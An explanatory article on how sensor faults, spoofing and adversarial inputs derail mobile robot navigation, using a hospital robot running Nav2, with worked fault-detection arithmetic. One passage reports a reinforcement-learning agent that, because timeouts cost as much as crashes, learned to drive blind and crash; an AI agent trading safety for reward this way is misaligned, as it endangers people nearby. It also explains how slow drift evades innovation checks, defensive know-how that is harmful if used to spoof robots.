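# Sensor Faults and Adversarial Perception in Mobile Robot Navigation

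## How a mobile robot turns sensor readings into movement

A mobile robot is a machine that moves through its surroundings under its own control. Examples include delivery robots, robot vacuum cleaners, drones, self-driving cars and the machines that carry linen and medicine around hospitals. These robots act on sensor readings, which are sometimes false. A sensor may break, come loose or meet a surface it cannot measure, such as a pane of glass. Someone may also cause false readings on purpose, with a laser, a radio transmitter or a printed picture. Engineers have long studied accidental faults under the name fault detection. Deliberate attacks belong to a newer field of security research, which overlaps with the study of how machine-learning systems fail under attack. In both cases, the damage depends on what the robot's software does with the false reading.

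The navigation stack is the software that turns sensor readings into motion, through programs for position estimation, mapping, object detection, planning and control. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe its work as a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting, in which each action changes the next sensor readings. Many robots run Nav2, an open-source stack that is part of the Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2), a toolkit for linking robot programs. Macenski, Moore and colleagues (2023) explain each part of Nav2 in *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers*.

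One example is a hospital robot that runs Nav2. It has a LiDAR (a laser distance sensor), a depth camera, wheel encoders, an inertial measurement unit, and a floor map from an earlier survey of the building. A nurse sends it to find a red supply cart on a ward and stop beside it. The map does not show the cart because staff move it every day.

### The sensors and their assumptions

The wheel encoders measure rotation. In the common optical type, a slotted disc turns with the wheel, light shines through the slots, and a photodiode produces a pulse for each one. Software multiplies the pulse count by the distance the wheel rolls per pulse. Gammelli and colleagues note that engineers often treat the count as perfect because other errors are much larger. The calculated distance is accurate only if the wheel grips the floor and its diameter matches the value set in the software. A wheel 20 cm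 across advances 63 cm per turn, and the robot records that distance even if the wheel slips on a wet patch of floor.

The inertial measurement unit (IMU) contains gyroscopes, which measure how fast the robot is turning, and accelerometers, which measure acceleration, including gravity. To calculate position, software integrates the turning rate to get the orientation, uses the orientation to subtract gravity from the measured acceleration, and integrates the result twice. If the tilt estimate is off by one degree, about 0.17 m/s² of gravity stays in the forward acceleration, and after ten seconds the calculated position is off by more than 8 m. Macenski and colleagues therefore warn against relying on acceleration readings without a separate reference for speed or position. In their own test, they used only the IMU's turning rates.

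Adding up the robot's motion in this way, without sensing its surroundings, is called dead reckoning, and the resulting position estimate drifts. In that test, a wheeled robot drove a 541-metre route through a commercial building while two ROS 2 programs estimated its position from encoders and gyroscopes alone. By the end, one estimate was off by 4.25 m and the other by 2.81 m. Both errors are under 1% of the distance, which is good performance, but either is large enough to put a hospital robot in the wrong room.

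The LiDAR looks outward. It fires a laser pulse, waits for the echo, and computes the distance d to the surface from the round-trip time Δt and the speed of light c:

d = c·Δt/2

The formula divides by two because the light covers the distance twice. A wall 3 m away returns the pulse after 20 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the measured distance by 15 cm. The formula assumes that the detected light is the sensor's own and that it travelled straight to one surface and straight back. If a polished surface reflects the pulse along an indirect path, the sensor still halves the total path length and places a point at that distance in the direction it fired.

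Depth cameras produce a colour image and a distance for each pixel. Some project an infrared pattern and measure how the scene deforms it, some time the light as a LiDAR does, and some compare two infrared images taken side by side. Most consumer models work between about 0.5 and 5 m, according to Gammelli and colleagues, and the error grows with the square of the distance, from millimetres at one metre to several centimetres at full range. Sunlight interferes with these cameras. They also cannot measure transparent or highly reflective surfaces, such as the glass doors, steel lifts and polished floors common in hospitals, because all these methods rely on the surface scattering light back towards the camera.

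### One cycle, from reading to motor command

The navigation stack first estimates the robot's position. It updates the previous position by dead reckoning, then corrects the result by comparing the newest laser scan with the floor map. Nav2 usually makes this correction with AMCL, a program that keeps many candidate positions, moves each by the distance measured at the wheels, and scores each by how well the scan would fit the map from there. Candidates with high scores are more likely to be kept for the next round. Macenski and colleagues put the accuracy at 5 cm or better in many practical environments.

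Robots often merge several such estimates with a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with new measurements and weights each by its uncertainty. Suppose dead reckoning puts the hospital robot 10.00 m along a corridor, give or take 20 cm, and the laser puts it at 10.30 m, give or take 10 cm. Weight falls with the square of the uncertainty, so the filter gives the laser four times the weight and estimates 10.24 m. The 30 cm gap between prediction and measurement is called the innovation, and an unusually large one is commonly treated as a sign of a faulty sensor. The uncertainties come from the software's model of each sensor, so a sensor with a small stated uncertainty and a large real error pulls the estimate a long way.

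Next the robot must determine where it can drive. Its floor map is an occupancy grid, in which each cell holds the estimated probability of an obstacle. The planner uses a related grid, the costmap, whose cells typically measure 5 cm by 5 cm and hold a number from 0 to 255. A value of 254 marks an obstacle, 255 marks unknown space, and lower values make the planner more likely to route through a cell. Nav2 fills the costmap in layers, beginning with the stored map. The obstacle layer then adds live readings. For each laser point, it draws a line from the sensor and marks the cell at the far end as occupied and every cell on the way as free. A reading that is too short therefore creates a phantom obstacle, and one that is too long can erase a real obstacle. For noisy sensors such as sonar, Nav2 weighs probabilities before it marks any cells. It skips that step for lasers and depth cameras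 because they are highly accurate, which is a reasonable way to gain speed as long as the readings can be trusted.

A further layer spreads cost outward from each obstacle so that paths keep their distance. At distance d from the obstacle, for a robot of radius r, the cost is

cost = 253·e^(−ω(d − r))

where ω sets how quickly the cost fades. With ω at 3 per metre, a cell half a metre beyond the robot's radius costs about 56. A single phantom point thus affects a whole disc of floor around it.

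*Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024) describes the older ROS stack, which takes in odometry (the robot's measured motion), sensor readings and a goal pose (a position and a heading), and outputs velocity commands. The stack does not find the cart, so a person or another program has to supply the goal. In the hospital robot, that starts with an object detector, a neural network that scans the colour image and returns a box, a label such as "red cart" and a confidence score. Software reads the depth Z at the box and converts the box's pixel column u into a sideways distance, X = (u − u₀)·Z/α, where u₀ is the image centre and α is the focal length in pixels. It then computes a goal beside the cart. The calculation assumes that whatever the detector labels a cart is a cart, and that the depth reading is correct.

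The planner then searches the costmap for the lowest-cost route to the goal. One of Nav2's planners calculates the cost of each step as its length multiplied by 1 + w·(cost/maximum cost), with w set by the operator, so the route bends away from high-cost cells. *The Marathon 2* (2020), which introduced Nav2, describes a standard setup in which the robot replans once a second. If no route exists, the robot clears old obstacles from the costmap and tries again. If that fails too, it spins in place to take new readings, and then waits for whatever is in the way to move.

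A controller turns the route into a forward speed and a turning rate, which the wheel motors carry out. How the robot responds to an obstacle, real or false, depends on the controller. One of Nav2's controllers simulates a thousand or more short trajectories, fifty times a second in a typical setting, and sends the first command of the best one, so it can steer around the obstacle. Simpler path-following controllers stop in front of it and wait.

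Finally, the robot tests whether it has arrived. Nav2's default test, *SimpleGoalChecker*, passes when the robot is within 0.25 m of the goal position and within 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees) of the goal heading. The stricter *StoppedGoalChecker* also requires the robot to have nearly stopped. Both compare the estimated pose with the goal pose but don't check that a red cart is there, so an error in the position estimate or in the detector's goal goes undetected unless the builder adds a check of the target itself.

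These steps run at different rates, each using the latest output of the others. Gammelli and colleagues describe a drone that detects objects 30 times a second, updates its 3D map twice a second, plans ten times a second and corrects its flight 200 times a second. A brief false reading may therefore end before the next map update, or it may enter the map and stay there long after the sensor has recovered.

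The same design is also used outside hospitals. *OpenPodcar2* (2026) uses Nav2, with the same division into costmap, planner and controller, on a vehicle with car-like steering. The main differences outdoors are in sensing: satellite positioning is available, sunlight interferes with the depth camera, and distances are longer.

### Faults, spoofing, jamming and adversarial input

Reliability engineers use the standard terms fault, error and failure to describe how a small defect becomes a large one. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* describes a chain in which a fault produces an error inside the system, and the error propagates until the system fails to provide its service. For the hospital robot, the fault is a slipping wheel, the error is a wrong position estimate, and the failure is that nobody finds the cart.

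A sensor fault is an unintended wrong reading caused by a problem with the sensor, its mounting, its timing or its surroundings. Spoofing is deliberately making a sensor report something false but plausible, such as an obstacle in an empty corridor. Jamming is deliberately overwhelming a sensor with noise so that it reports nothing useful. Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) exclude jamming from *SoK*, their survey of spoofing attacks on robotic vehicles, because it gives the attacker little control over the vehicle and is generally easy to notice.

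An adversarial input is something placed in the scene or signal to make a perception system make a mistake. The idea comes from machine learning, where NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an adversarial example as a slightly altered input that changes a model's output to one the attacker chose. For example, a patterned sticker on a door sign can cause the network that interprets the camera's image to misinterpret the sign, even though the camera records the sticker accurately. Usage varies, and Xu and colleagues count such stickers as camera spoofing.

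The cause of a false reading matters a great deal for defence, even though the robot hits the wall either way. Engineers commonly assume that random sensor errors average out to zero, and much of the mathematics of position estimation depends on this assumption. If single readings scatter by 3 cm, the average of a hundred independent readings scatters by only 3 mm. But if an attacker shifts every reading by 3 cm in the same direction, the average also shifts by 3 cm. Redundant sensors also give less protection against an attacker than against random faults. Two sensors that each fail independently in one hour out of a thousand will fail together in one hour out of a million, but an attacker can choose to disturb both at the same time.

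Many sensor faults are not random. Gammelli and colleagues point out that a sonar facing certain materials tends to overestimate distance. A glass door also causes much the same laser error each time. Attackers can imitate faults, and *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks* (2023), which deals with this case, warns that a wrong diagnosis can lead to the wrong remedy. Unlike a fault, however, an attacker can choose what to do, including how to stay hidden. In *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) recount earlier results in which an attacker who knows the system's model builds false sensor data that a check on Kalman-filter innovations cannot detect. That literature mostly assumes the attacker can alter data on the network between plant and controller, which is a far stronger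 position than that of someone in a corridor with a laser pointer.

One response is to design for the worst error within stated limits, whatever its cause. *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) takes this approach and uses one detection method for both faults and attacks. Designers must state the limits, which is harder to do for attacks than for faults.

### How the task fails

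A false reading matters to the hospital when the robot does the wrong thing. Five kinds of failure cover most cases:

- Collision. The laser passes through a glass door, the costmap shows free floor, and the robot drives into the door.
- Stopping for nothing. A false echo puts a phantom in the middle of an empty corridor, and the robot brakes and blocks the way for a bed behind it.
- Wrong position. The wheels slip on a wet floor beside a long, featureless wall, where the laser has little to correct against. The robot's estimate runs ahead of its true position and it turns one door too soon.
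- Wrong target. The detector finds a red cart in a poster, and the robot parks neatly in front of the poster. The pictured cart is a false target: a reflection, picture or projection that the robot takes for the object it was sent to find or follow.
- Stopping too early or never. The depth camera reports the cart 2 m away when it is 5 m away, and the robot announces its arrival in mid-corridor. Or a phantom covers the goal, no route exists, and the robot goes on clearing its costmap, spinning and waiting.

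Many published attacks cause a perception error but not a wrong action. Xu and colleagues distinguish perception-level attacks, which make one perception function compute a wrong state, from vehicle-level attacks, in which the wrong state passes through planning and control and leads to a wrong action. They also distinguish errors about the vehicle itself, such as its position and speed, from errors about its surroundings, such as obstacles. One kind of error can cause the other. In one attack they describe, false IMU data triggers an unneeded correction for camera shake, which blurs the image and causes the object detector to misread the scene.

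Turning a perception error into a change in the vehicle's movement is often the hard part of an attack. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, stresses that success against one component does not guarantee harm to the system. In its worked example, an attacker uses a laser to make a self-driving car detect a phantom vehicle. The phantom has to appear close to the car to force hard braking directly, and creating one within 5 m is difficult against modern LiDARs. A phantom moving at medium range is easier to create, and the car's prediction software may extend its path into a collision, causing the car to brake.

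That second route runs through tracking and prediction modules, which, according to the same survey, self-driving cars add to the simpler design of ground robots and drones. The hospital robot may lack these modules, in which case the route does not exist. The robot also moves slowly, and Xu and colleagues expect slower indoor vehicles to suffer less damage in some crashes. But it has no satellite positioning indoors, so it relies more on its laser, wheel and IMU readings. An attack success rate measured on a car, or on an object detector alone, does not necessarily apply to such a robot. Both surveys also assume a stack with separate modules. A vision-language-action model, a learned policy that maps camera images and a written instruction directly to robot actions, has no costmap or separate planner in which to look for the error.

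## Sensor faults and how they carry a robot off course

Robot sensors fail in a fairly small number of ways. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts camera, LiDAR and radar faults by origin: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these. Its subject is self-driving cars, but the LiDAR on an indoor robot also has a light detector that ages and a plug that vibration can loosen. Wheel encoders and IMUs, which the taxonomy leaves out, also have some faults with different causes. The table lists nine common faults, with a physical cause for each and its effect on the hospital robot.

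| Fault | Example of a cause | Effect on the hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck value | A software error leaves the last camera frame in memory | The detector keeps reporting a cart that has left the view |
| No signal | Vibration loosens the LiDAR's plug | New obstacles are missing from the costmap, and dead reckoning runs uncorrected |
| Bias | The gyroscope sets its zero at start-up while someone is pushing the robot | With an error of 0.1° per second, the heading is 6° off after a minute |
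| Scale error | One tyre wears down | Every distance computed for that wheel is too long by the same percentage |
| Slow drift | The LiDAR warms up during a shift | The measured distance to the same wall slowly changes |
| Excess noise | The LiDAR's light detector ages | Stray points become phantom obstacles |
| Late data | An overheated processor slows down | At 1 m/s, a scan that is 0.2 s old shows the wall ahead 20 cm too far away |
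| Shifted mounting | A bracket loosens and the LiDAR turns by 2° | An object 5 m away appears 17 cm to one side |
| Dirty or blinded lens | Dust, condensation or low sun through a window | The detector misses the cart |

*A Survey on Data Quality for Dependable Monitoring in Wireless Sensor Networks* adds a fault called trimming, in which readings are correct within a range and wrong outside it. For example, a gyroscope gives wrong readings when a robot spins faster than the sensor can measure. Large errors are often easier to deal with than small ones. A stuck value is easy to identify, according to *Current Status and Prospects of Research on Sensor Fault Diagnosis*, a review of agricultural sensors, but a small bias or scale error leaves every reading plausible.

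Engineers can imitate most of these faults by altering recorded or simulated data. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) describes a system that tests an autonomous racing car by delaying messages, multiplying their values, or adding a constant or random noise to them. Possenti and colleagues provide 94 fault routines, each with four levels of severity. Their paper shows the altered images and scans but does not measure how a vehicle responds to them.

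### A fault model for wheel speed

Heydari Shahna, Mustalahti and Mattila (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Control for System Availability and Continuous Operation*, describe several faults of a wheel-speed sensor with one equation:

ω = (1 − ε)·ω_a + ε·ω_sat

Here ω is the reported speed, ω_a is the wheel's true speed and ω_sat is a false signal. The number ε, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the reading comes from the false signal. For a wheel that is really turning at 10 radians per second, the cases are:

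- Accurate (ε = 0). The sensor reports 10.
- Stuck (ε = 1, ω_sat not zero). The sensor reports the false signal, say 6, whatever the wheel does.
- No signal (ε = 1, ω_sat = 0). The sensor reports 0.
- Inefficient (ε between 0 and 1, ω_sat = 0). The sensor reports a share of the true speed. With ε = 0.1 it reports 9, which is a scale error.
- Noise-affected (ε between 0 and 1, ω_sat not zero). The sensor reports a mixture. With ε = 0.1 and a false signal of 5 it reports 9.5, and the reading fluctuates if the false signal does.

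When a speed sensor sticks or stops reporting, its output contains no information about the true speed. A speed controller that receives a false zero may respond by driving the wheel harder. The robot can tolerate a short fault, but if the fault lasts, the operator has to stop the robot for repairs.

The equation has no term for late data, and it represents readings that are too high awkwardly. With ω_sat at zero, the sensor can only read low, so modeling an encoder that always reads 1% high requires adding a false signal proportional to the true speed.

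Heydari Shahna and colleagues tested their controller on a boom lift weighing about 6.5 tonnes, on icy ground at −8 °C. They injected faults into the speed sensors and drive valves of its four wheels. Their controller's average error in wheel speed was 0.019 m/s, compared with 0.021 to 0.035 m/s for four other controllers. The lift's top speed was 0.36 m/s. A person steered with a joystick, so the result concerns only speed control. An autonomous robot would also have to work out its position from the faulty readings.

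### How a 1% encoder error grows

Suppose the hospital robot's wheels are 0.5 m apart and its right encoder reads 1% high. A worn tyre is enough to cause this. *Do We Still Need to Work on Odometry for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) gives the standard formula for the distance a wheel has rolled:

d = (2πr/N)·Δc

where r is the wheel's radius, N is the number of encoder counts per turn and Δc is the number of new counts. If the software assumes a radius of 10 cm and the tyre has lost 1 mm, each computed distance is about 1% too long.

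The robot now drives 20 m in a straight line. The left wheel's computed distance is 20.0 m and the right wheel's is 20.2 m. The software treats the difference as a turn to the left, of an angle equal to the difference divided by the distance L between the wheels:

Δθ = (20.2 − 20.0)/0.5 = 0.4 radians, or about 23°

The heading error grows in proportion to the distance driven. The sideways error grows with the square of the distance, because each new metre is added in a direction that is more wrong than the last. For a scale error e and a distance s, it is approximately

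y ≈ e·s²/(2L) = 0.01 × 20²/(2 × 0.5) = 4 m

The same formula gives an error of 25 cm after 5 m and 1 m after 10 m. Most of this error comes from the mismatch between the wheel readings. If both encoders read 1% high, the heading would stay correct and the position would be only 20 cm off after 20 m.

If the robot uses the laser to stay in the middle of a corridor, it drives straight, but its estimated path bends to the left. If it steers by the wheel estimate alone, it corrects for a left turn that never happened and veers about 4 m to the right. *Learning Geometrically-Constrained Hidden Markov Models for Robot Navigation* (2011) describes a similar problem, in which a misaligned left wheel drags a robot to the left and constant corrections to the right keep it centred in a corridor. The paper uses recordings from a robot called Ramona, which drove repeatedly around a loop of corridors,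 to illustrate how such rotational errors accumulate.

An error of 1% is realistic. *Collecting Larg-Scale Robotic Datasets on a High-Speed Mobile Platform* (2024) describes a converted flatbed vehicle whose movements, calculated from its measured wheel radius and wheel spacing, were off by several percent when checked with a tape measure. A gyroscope helps a great deal because it measures turning without using the wheels. *Self-calibration of a differential wheeled robot* (2015) reports gyroscope drift of about 2° per minute on small moving robots. At 1 m/s, that drift would add up to less than 1° over the 20 m drive, compared with 23° from the mismatched encoders.

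Wheel slip causes a similar error much faster. In *Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Maneuvers in Differential-Drive Mobile Robots*, Mandve and Kant (2026) ran 540 trials of emergency braking and turning with a small two-wheeled robot on a tile floor, and compared its sensor readings with those from an overhead camera. In the two manoeuvres that spin the wheels in opposite directions, the encoders' average heading error rose from about 4° at an approach speed of 45 cm/s to about 9° at 65 cm/s, while the gyroscope's error stayed near 3°. A 9° heading error would put the position estimate about 1.6 m off to the side after another 10 m of driving.

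Each extra degree of encoder error was associated with about 20% lower odds of avoiding the obstacle, after adjustment for speed, distance and type of manoeuvre. Mandve and Kant do not claim that slip caused the failures. Their obstacle was a virtual line on the floor, and they tested one robot on one surface. The result is still relevant to delivery robots, which also have to brake and turn suddenly when someone steps in front of them.

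### From a wrong position to a wrong route

On the hospital robot, laser corrections would normally remove the encoder error before it grew. Over half a metre, the 1% mismatch adds about 0.6° of heading error and a few millimetres of sideways error, both easy to correct against a nearby wall. Corridor walls help with this fault because the laser can use them to measure the robot's heading and its distance from each side. They help less when both encoders read high, because the error is then in the robot's position along the corridor.

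The error in the robot's estimated position can build up in a large lobby where the walls are out of range, or in a crowd that hides them. A faulty LiDAR also makes it harder to correct the error by comparing scans with the floor map. *Scenario Execution for Robotics* (2024) describes a simulated test of AMCL, the program that makes this comparison, in which the position estimate got worse as the team added noise to the laser readings or dropped more of them. The paper presents the test as a demonstration of its software, so it does not establish how much noise a robot can tolerate.

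After 20 m without correction, the estimated position is 4 m to the left of the robot's true position, or 80 cells on a costmap with 5 cm cells. On the floor map, the estimated position may be inside a wall or in the next room. The software also records new obstacles in the wrong cells. If the laser detects a bed 3 m straight ahead, the software places it about 5 m to the left of its true position, because the heading error adds to the position error.

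The robot can still avoid that bed because the bed's stored position and the robot's estimated position share the same error, so the distance between them is correct. But anything the robot recorded earlier, or knows only from the floor map, is in the wrong place relative to the robot. The planner may therefore try to route the robot through a doorway on the map and send it towards a solid wall. The laser then detects the wall, and the robot may find no route or, if there is a real door nearby, enter the wrong room. Nav2's default arrival test cannot catch this error, which reaches 0.25 m, the test's whole tolerance, after 5 m of uncorrected driving.

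Late data can spread through the software in the same way. *Resilient Hybrid AI Navigation for Mobile Robots in Hazardous Cyber-Physical Environments* (Mahmoud, Saleh and Abbas, 2026) gives the example of a ground robot whose processor slows down in the heat. Position updates arrive late, but their error is still within the accepted limits. The planner makes a route from the old position, the motors have to work near their limits to follow it, and the robot strays further from the route as its safety margin shrinks. This example is an illustration in a review, not a measured result, but it shows why checking each part of the software separately can miss the problem.

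### Learned navigation with degraded sensors

Several research groups have measured how often robots complete a task when their sensors degrade, mostly using learned agents in simulation. An early example, *ROBUSTNAV* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021), trained agents in simulated apartments and tested them in 15 unseen ones. One task was to reach given coordinates, and the other was to find a named kind of object, such as a television, and stop within a metre of it with the object in view. The researchers applied seven kinds of image degradation and four kinds of motion error, in about 1,100 episodes per task. The table gives some of the success rates, with blur and dirt at their most severe setting.

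| Condition | Coordinates, camera only | Coordinates, camera and depth | Object, camera only | Object, camera and depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 98.8% | 98.5% | 31.1% | 35.6% |
| Out-of-focus camera | 75.9% | 99.1% | 5.0% | 19.2% |
| Dirt or drops on the lens | 33.6% | 98.9% | 6.8% | 21.1% |
| Robot veers 10° when moving forward | 95.7% | 93.4% | 29.7% | 34.1% |
| Robot cannot turn one way | 20.6% | 20.6% | 4.2% | 6.4% |

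Veering did little harm in the coordinate task because the agents received their position and heading from a simulated GPS and compass, so they could detect that they had veered and correct it. The motion errors changed how the robot moved, but its position readings stayed accurate. A faulty encoder makes those readings inaccurate, so the robot can't rely on them to correct its course.

Many failures in the object task happened because agents misjudged when to stop. Some announced their arrival too early, and others reached the object and kept going. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested a perfect stopping rule, which ended the episode as soon as the object was in range and in view. In normal conditions this added about 7 percentage points to the success rate. With both an out-of-focus camera and veering, it added about 14 points, raising success from under 5% to about 18%.

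The depth readings in these tests were always clean, which makes a depth sensor look like a very good backup. *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) degraded the depth readings too. It tested seven newer agents in simulated homes, some searching for objects and others following written directions. Random depth noise cut success from 50% to 2% for L3MVN and from 50% to 0% for VLFM, both object-finding agents. VLFM had been the most robust of the seven when only the camera images were degraded. Missing depth readings, which glass can cause, cut L3MVN's success to 25%.

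Jiang and colleagues attribute these collapses to bad depth readings distorting the agent's occupancy grid. A third object-finding agent, WMNav, fell only from 55% to 49% under the same noise. It chooses where to go mainly from colour images and uses depth for geometry. So an extra sensor makes a robot more robust only if the software can cope when that sensor fails.

Training with degraded data helps, but unevenly. In the 2021 tests, training on randomly cropped, shifted and recoloured images raised success with a narrowed camera view from 42% to 72%, but lowered success with a dirty lens from 34% to 24%. Jiang and colleagues trained ETPNav, an agent that follows written directions, on the faults themselves. When the same fault lasted throughout each training episode, the agent kept an average of 92% of its normal success under image faults and 72% under depth faults. The depth figure rose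 to 85% when the agent also learned from an already robust version of itself.

In a small laboratory trial with a real robot, ETPNav reached its goal in 25 steps in normal conditions, 50 with dark, noisy images and 52 when the image repeatedly went black. After training with faults, it needed 42 and 46 steps in the two degraded conditions. Uni-NaVid, which uses only a camera, failed in both. The benchmark includes wheel slip only through its effect on the image, such as blur, so it does not test a drifting position estimate either.

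*Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues, 2024) examines how much such training reduces performance in normal conditions. A simulated robot drove through a 10 m by 10 m maze containing a square failure zone, where either the LiDAR readings had errors of up to several metres or the camera image went black. The researchers compared four reinforcement-learning methods, which learn by trial and error from rewards. They trained each method with and without failure zones, and called the training with zones adversarial.

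DreamerV3, a method that learns an internal model of its surroundings, did best with the camera. Training with 3 m zones raised its success in such zones from 73.2% to 80.6% but lowered it in the normal maze from 90.8% to 86.4%. The trade-off was steeper for PPO, a widely used method, with LiDAR. Its success rose from 35.2% to 54.0% in 7 m zones but fell from 83.0% to 68.0% in the normal maze. A third method, TD3, did worse with LiDAR in every condition after adversarial training.

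Training with faults also changed how the robot failed, which the success rates don't show. In one set of 100 runs with 7 m LiDAR zones, the PPO agent trained without faults reached the goal 26 times, crashed 24 times and ran out of time in the other 50, often because it stopped moving inside the zone. The agent trained with faults reached the goal 49 times and crashed 51 times. Wisniewski and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which deducted one point for running out of time, the same as for a crash. The agent therefore gained nothing by stopping instead of driving on blind. They consider this behaviour unacceptable where safety matters. A hospital would much prefer a robot that stops and calls for help, but an agent will learn to do that only if its training penalises a crash more than a delay.

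## Detecting and isolating a faulty sensor

Before a robot can stop and call for help, its software has to detect that a sensor has failed, and preferably work out which one. The usual method tests the innovation, the gap between a reading and the Kalman filter's prediction, and needs no extra hardware.

### The innovation test

Suppose a sensor measures how far the hospital robot has travelled along a corridor. Each new reading goes through four steps:

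1. The filter predicts the reading from its last position estimate and the robot's measured motion. Here it predicts 10.0 m.
2. It subtracts the prediction from the actual reading. The sensor reports 10.7 m, so the innovation ν is 0.7 m.
3. It scales the innovation by S, the variance (squared spread) that innovations should have when nothing is wrong. S is the variance of the prediction plus the variance of the sensor's noise. With 0.008 m² for the prediction and 0.032 m² for the sensor, S is 0.04 m², so a typical innovation is about 20 cm. The resulting score, the normalized innovation squared (NIS), is ν²/S = 0.7²/0.04 = 12.25.
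4. It compares the score with a threshold. If the sensor is healthy and its noise follows a bell curve, the scores follow a known statistical distribution called chi-squared, and 95% of them are below 3.84. The filter therefore rejects the reading.

A healthy sensor would produce a score of 12.25 or more only about once in 2,000 readings. The filter's gain, the share of each innovation that it adds to the position estimate, is 0.008/0.04 = 0.2, so accepting this reading would have moved the estimate by 14 cm.

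When a sensor reports several quantities at once, ν becomes a vector, S becomes a matrix, and the score is ν'S⁻¹ν. The 95% threshold rises to 7.81 for three quantities and 12.59 for six. In an extreme example from FusionCore, an open-source ROS 2 program, a satellite position that was 500 m off scored 60,505 against a threshold of 16.27 (Kharwar, 2026).

AMCL, the hospital robot's laser positioning program, is not a Kalman filter and does not compute S directly. A similar check is still possible, according to *Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques* (Chidambaram, Hylbert and Silva, 2025). The software predicts a reading from each candidate position, then uses their weighted average as the prediction and their scatter, plus sensor noise, as S.

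If the noise figures used to compute S are wrong, the threshold will be wrong too. Kharwar compared satellite positions with accurate reference data from a Segway-based robot that drove around a university campus. The software had assumed a standard deviation of 3 m in each direction, which would put about one position in a hundred more than 9 m off. In one run, one in a hundred was off by more than 230 m. *Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables* (2026) recommends setting the threshold from real data when the noise does not follow a bell curve or when errors persist from one reading to the next.

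Another approach is to add learned corrections to the Kalman filter itself, as *Schur-Neural KF* (2026) does for a simulated wheeled robot. Over 1,500 test runs, 95.4% of scores from healthy sensors fell below the 95% threshold and 99.1% fell below the 99% threshold. The faults in the paper's later simulations were bearing errors of about 15° to 19°, which are much easier to detect than a small bias.

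### Why slow drift passes

Now suppose that the same sensor develops a bias that grows by 1 cm with every update. To keep the arithmetic simple, leave out the noise and assume that the robot's motion is known exactly. At each update the filter closes 20% of the gap between its prediction and the reading, and then the bias widens the gap by another centimetre. With gain K and drift d per update, the innovation follows

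ν_next = (1 − K)·ν + d

and settles at d/K = 0.01/0.2 = 0.05 m. The score is 0.05²/0.04, or about 0.06, which is nowhere near 3.84. After 100 updates the sensor reads 1 m too far and the filter's estimate is wrong by about 0.95 m, with no alarm. The filter still reports an uncertainty of about 8 cm, because it calculates that figure from the assumed noise and not from the readings.

Adding the noise back changes little. *Input design for maximizing statistical detection of parametric faults* (2026) shows that in a linear filter, a fault's effect adds to the innovation that a healthy system would have produced. A healthy sensor exceeds the 95% threshold in 5% of readings, and this drifting one would exceed it in about 5.7%. The drift would cross the threshold by itself only if it exceeded about 8 cm per update, or 0.8 m/s at ten updates a second. Covert satellite spoofing also exploits the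 test's weakness in detecting slow drift.

A small sudden bias can also get through. If the sensor jumps by 30 cm, the first score is 2.25 and the filter accepts the reading. Ten updates later, the estimate has absorbed almost 90% of the error and the innovation is down to about 3 cm, which leaves little evidence of the fault even though the sensor is still off by 30 cm.

One remedy is to collect evidence over many readings. Gammelli and colleagues recommend a moving average of each sensor's NIS, which should be close to 1 for a healthy sensor that measures one quantity. This works well when a sensor becomes noisier, but it takes time. *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) simulated a sensor whose noise rose gradually from 1 m to 3 m, and its average score took about 40 updates to separate clearly from that of a healthy sensor.

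Averaging the scores is much less useful against the slow drift above, which raises the average only from 1 to 1.06. Over 100 readings, the average must exceed about 1.24 to be suspicious at the 95% level. Chidambaram and colleagues recommend the moving average for slow drifts, but they compare it with the threshold for a single reading. That threshold would be 3.84 for one quantity, so the test would be even less sensitive.

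It is better to average the innovations before squaring them, as *Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables* does. Random noise tends to cancel out, while a steady offset remains. For M readings with average innovation ν̄, the score is

T = M·ν̄²/S

The drifting sensor's 5 cm offset alone pushes T above 3.84 once the window contains 62 readings. By then the position estimate is more than half a metre off. A longer window can detect a smaller drift, but the robot drives longer on a wrong position estimate before the alarm.

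### Responding to a suspect sensor

The mildest response is to discard the reading and wait for the next one, which is appropriate for a brief spike. Chidambaram and colleagues injected a 0.3-second spike into the readings of a simulated satellite, and the filter rejected it and kept estimating the satellite's orientation accurately.

Discarding readings is risky when the error is in the prediction. If the robot's wheels slip and dead reckoning puts it 70 cm too far along the corridor, a correct laser position produces a large innovation and fails the test. The filter then continues on dead reckoning alone. Its uncertainty grows with each rejection, which increases S, so the filter may eventually accept laser readings again, but until then the robot's position estimate remains wrong.

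Software can also raise the noise it assumes for the suspect sensor, so that each reading has less influence. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a camera in a rainstorm. As the camera's scores rise, the filter relies more on radar, and the camera regains its influence when the rain stops. *FusionCore* continuously adjusts each sensor's assumed noise based on its last 50 innovations. *Mobility-Aware Localization in mmWave Channel* (2025), a paper on radio positioning, limits such adjustments to a factor between 0.5 and 2.

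Raising the assumed noise also loosens the innovation test. In the corridor example, quadrupling the sensor's variance to 0.128 m² increases S to 0.136 m². The 10.7 m reading that scored 12.25 now scores 3.6 and passes. It moves the estimate by 4 cm instead of 14 cm, but if the sensor keeps reporting the same error, the estimate will still follow it. Slow drift does not trigger the adjustment because its innovations are too small.

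A steady bias calls for a different treatment. The filter can add the bias b to the list of quantities it estimates and model each reading as

reading = true value + b + noise

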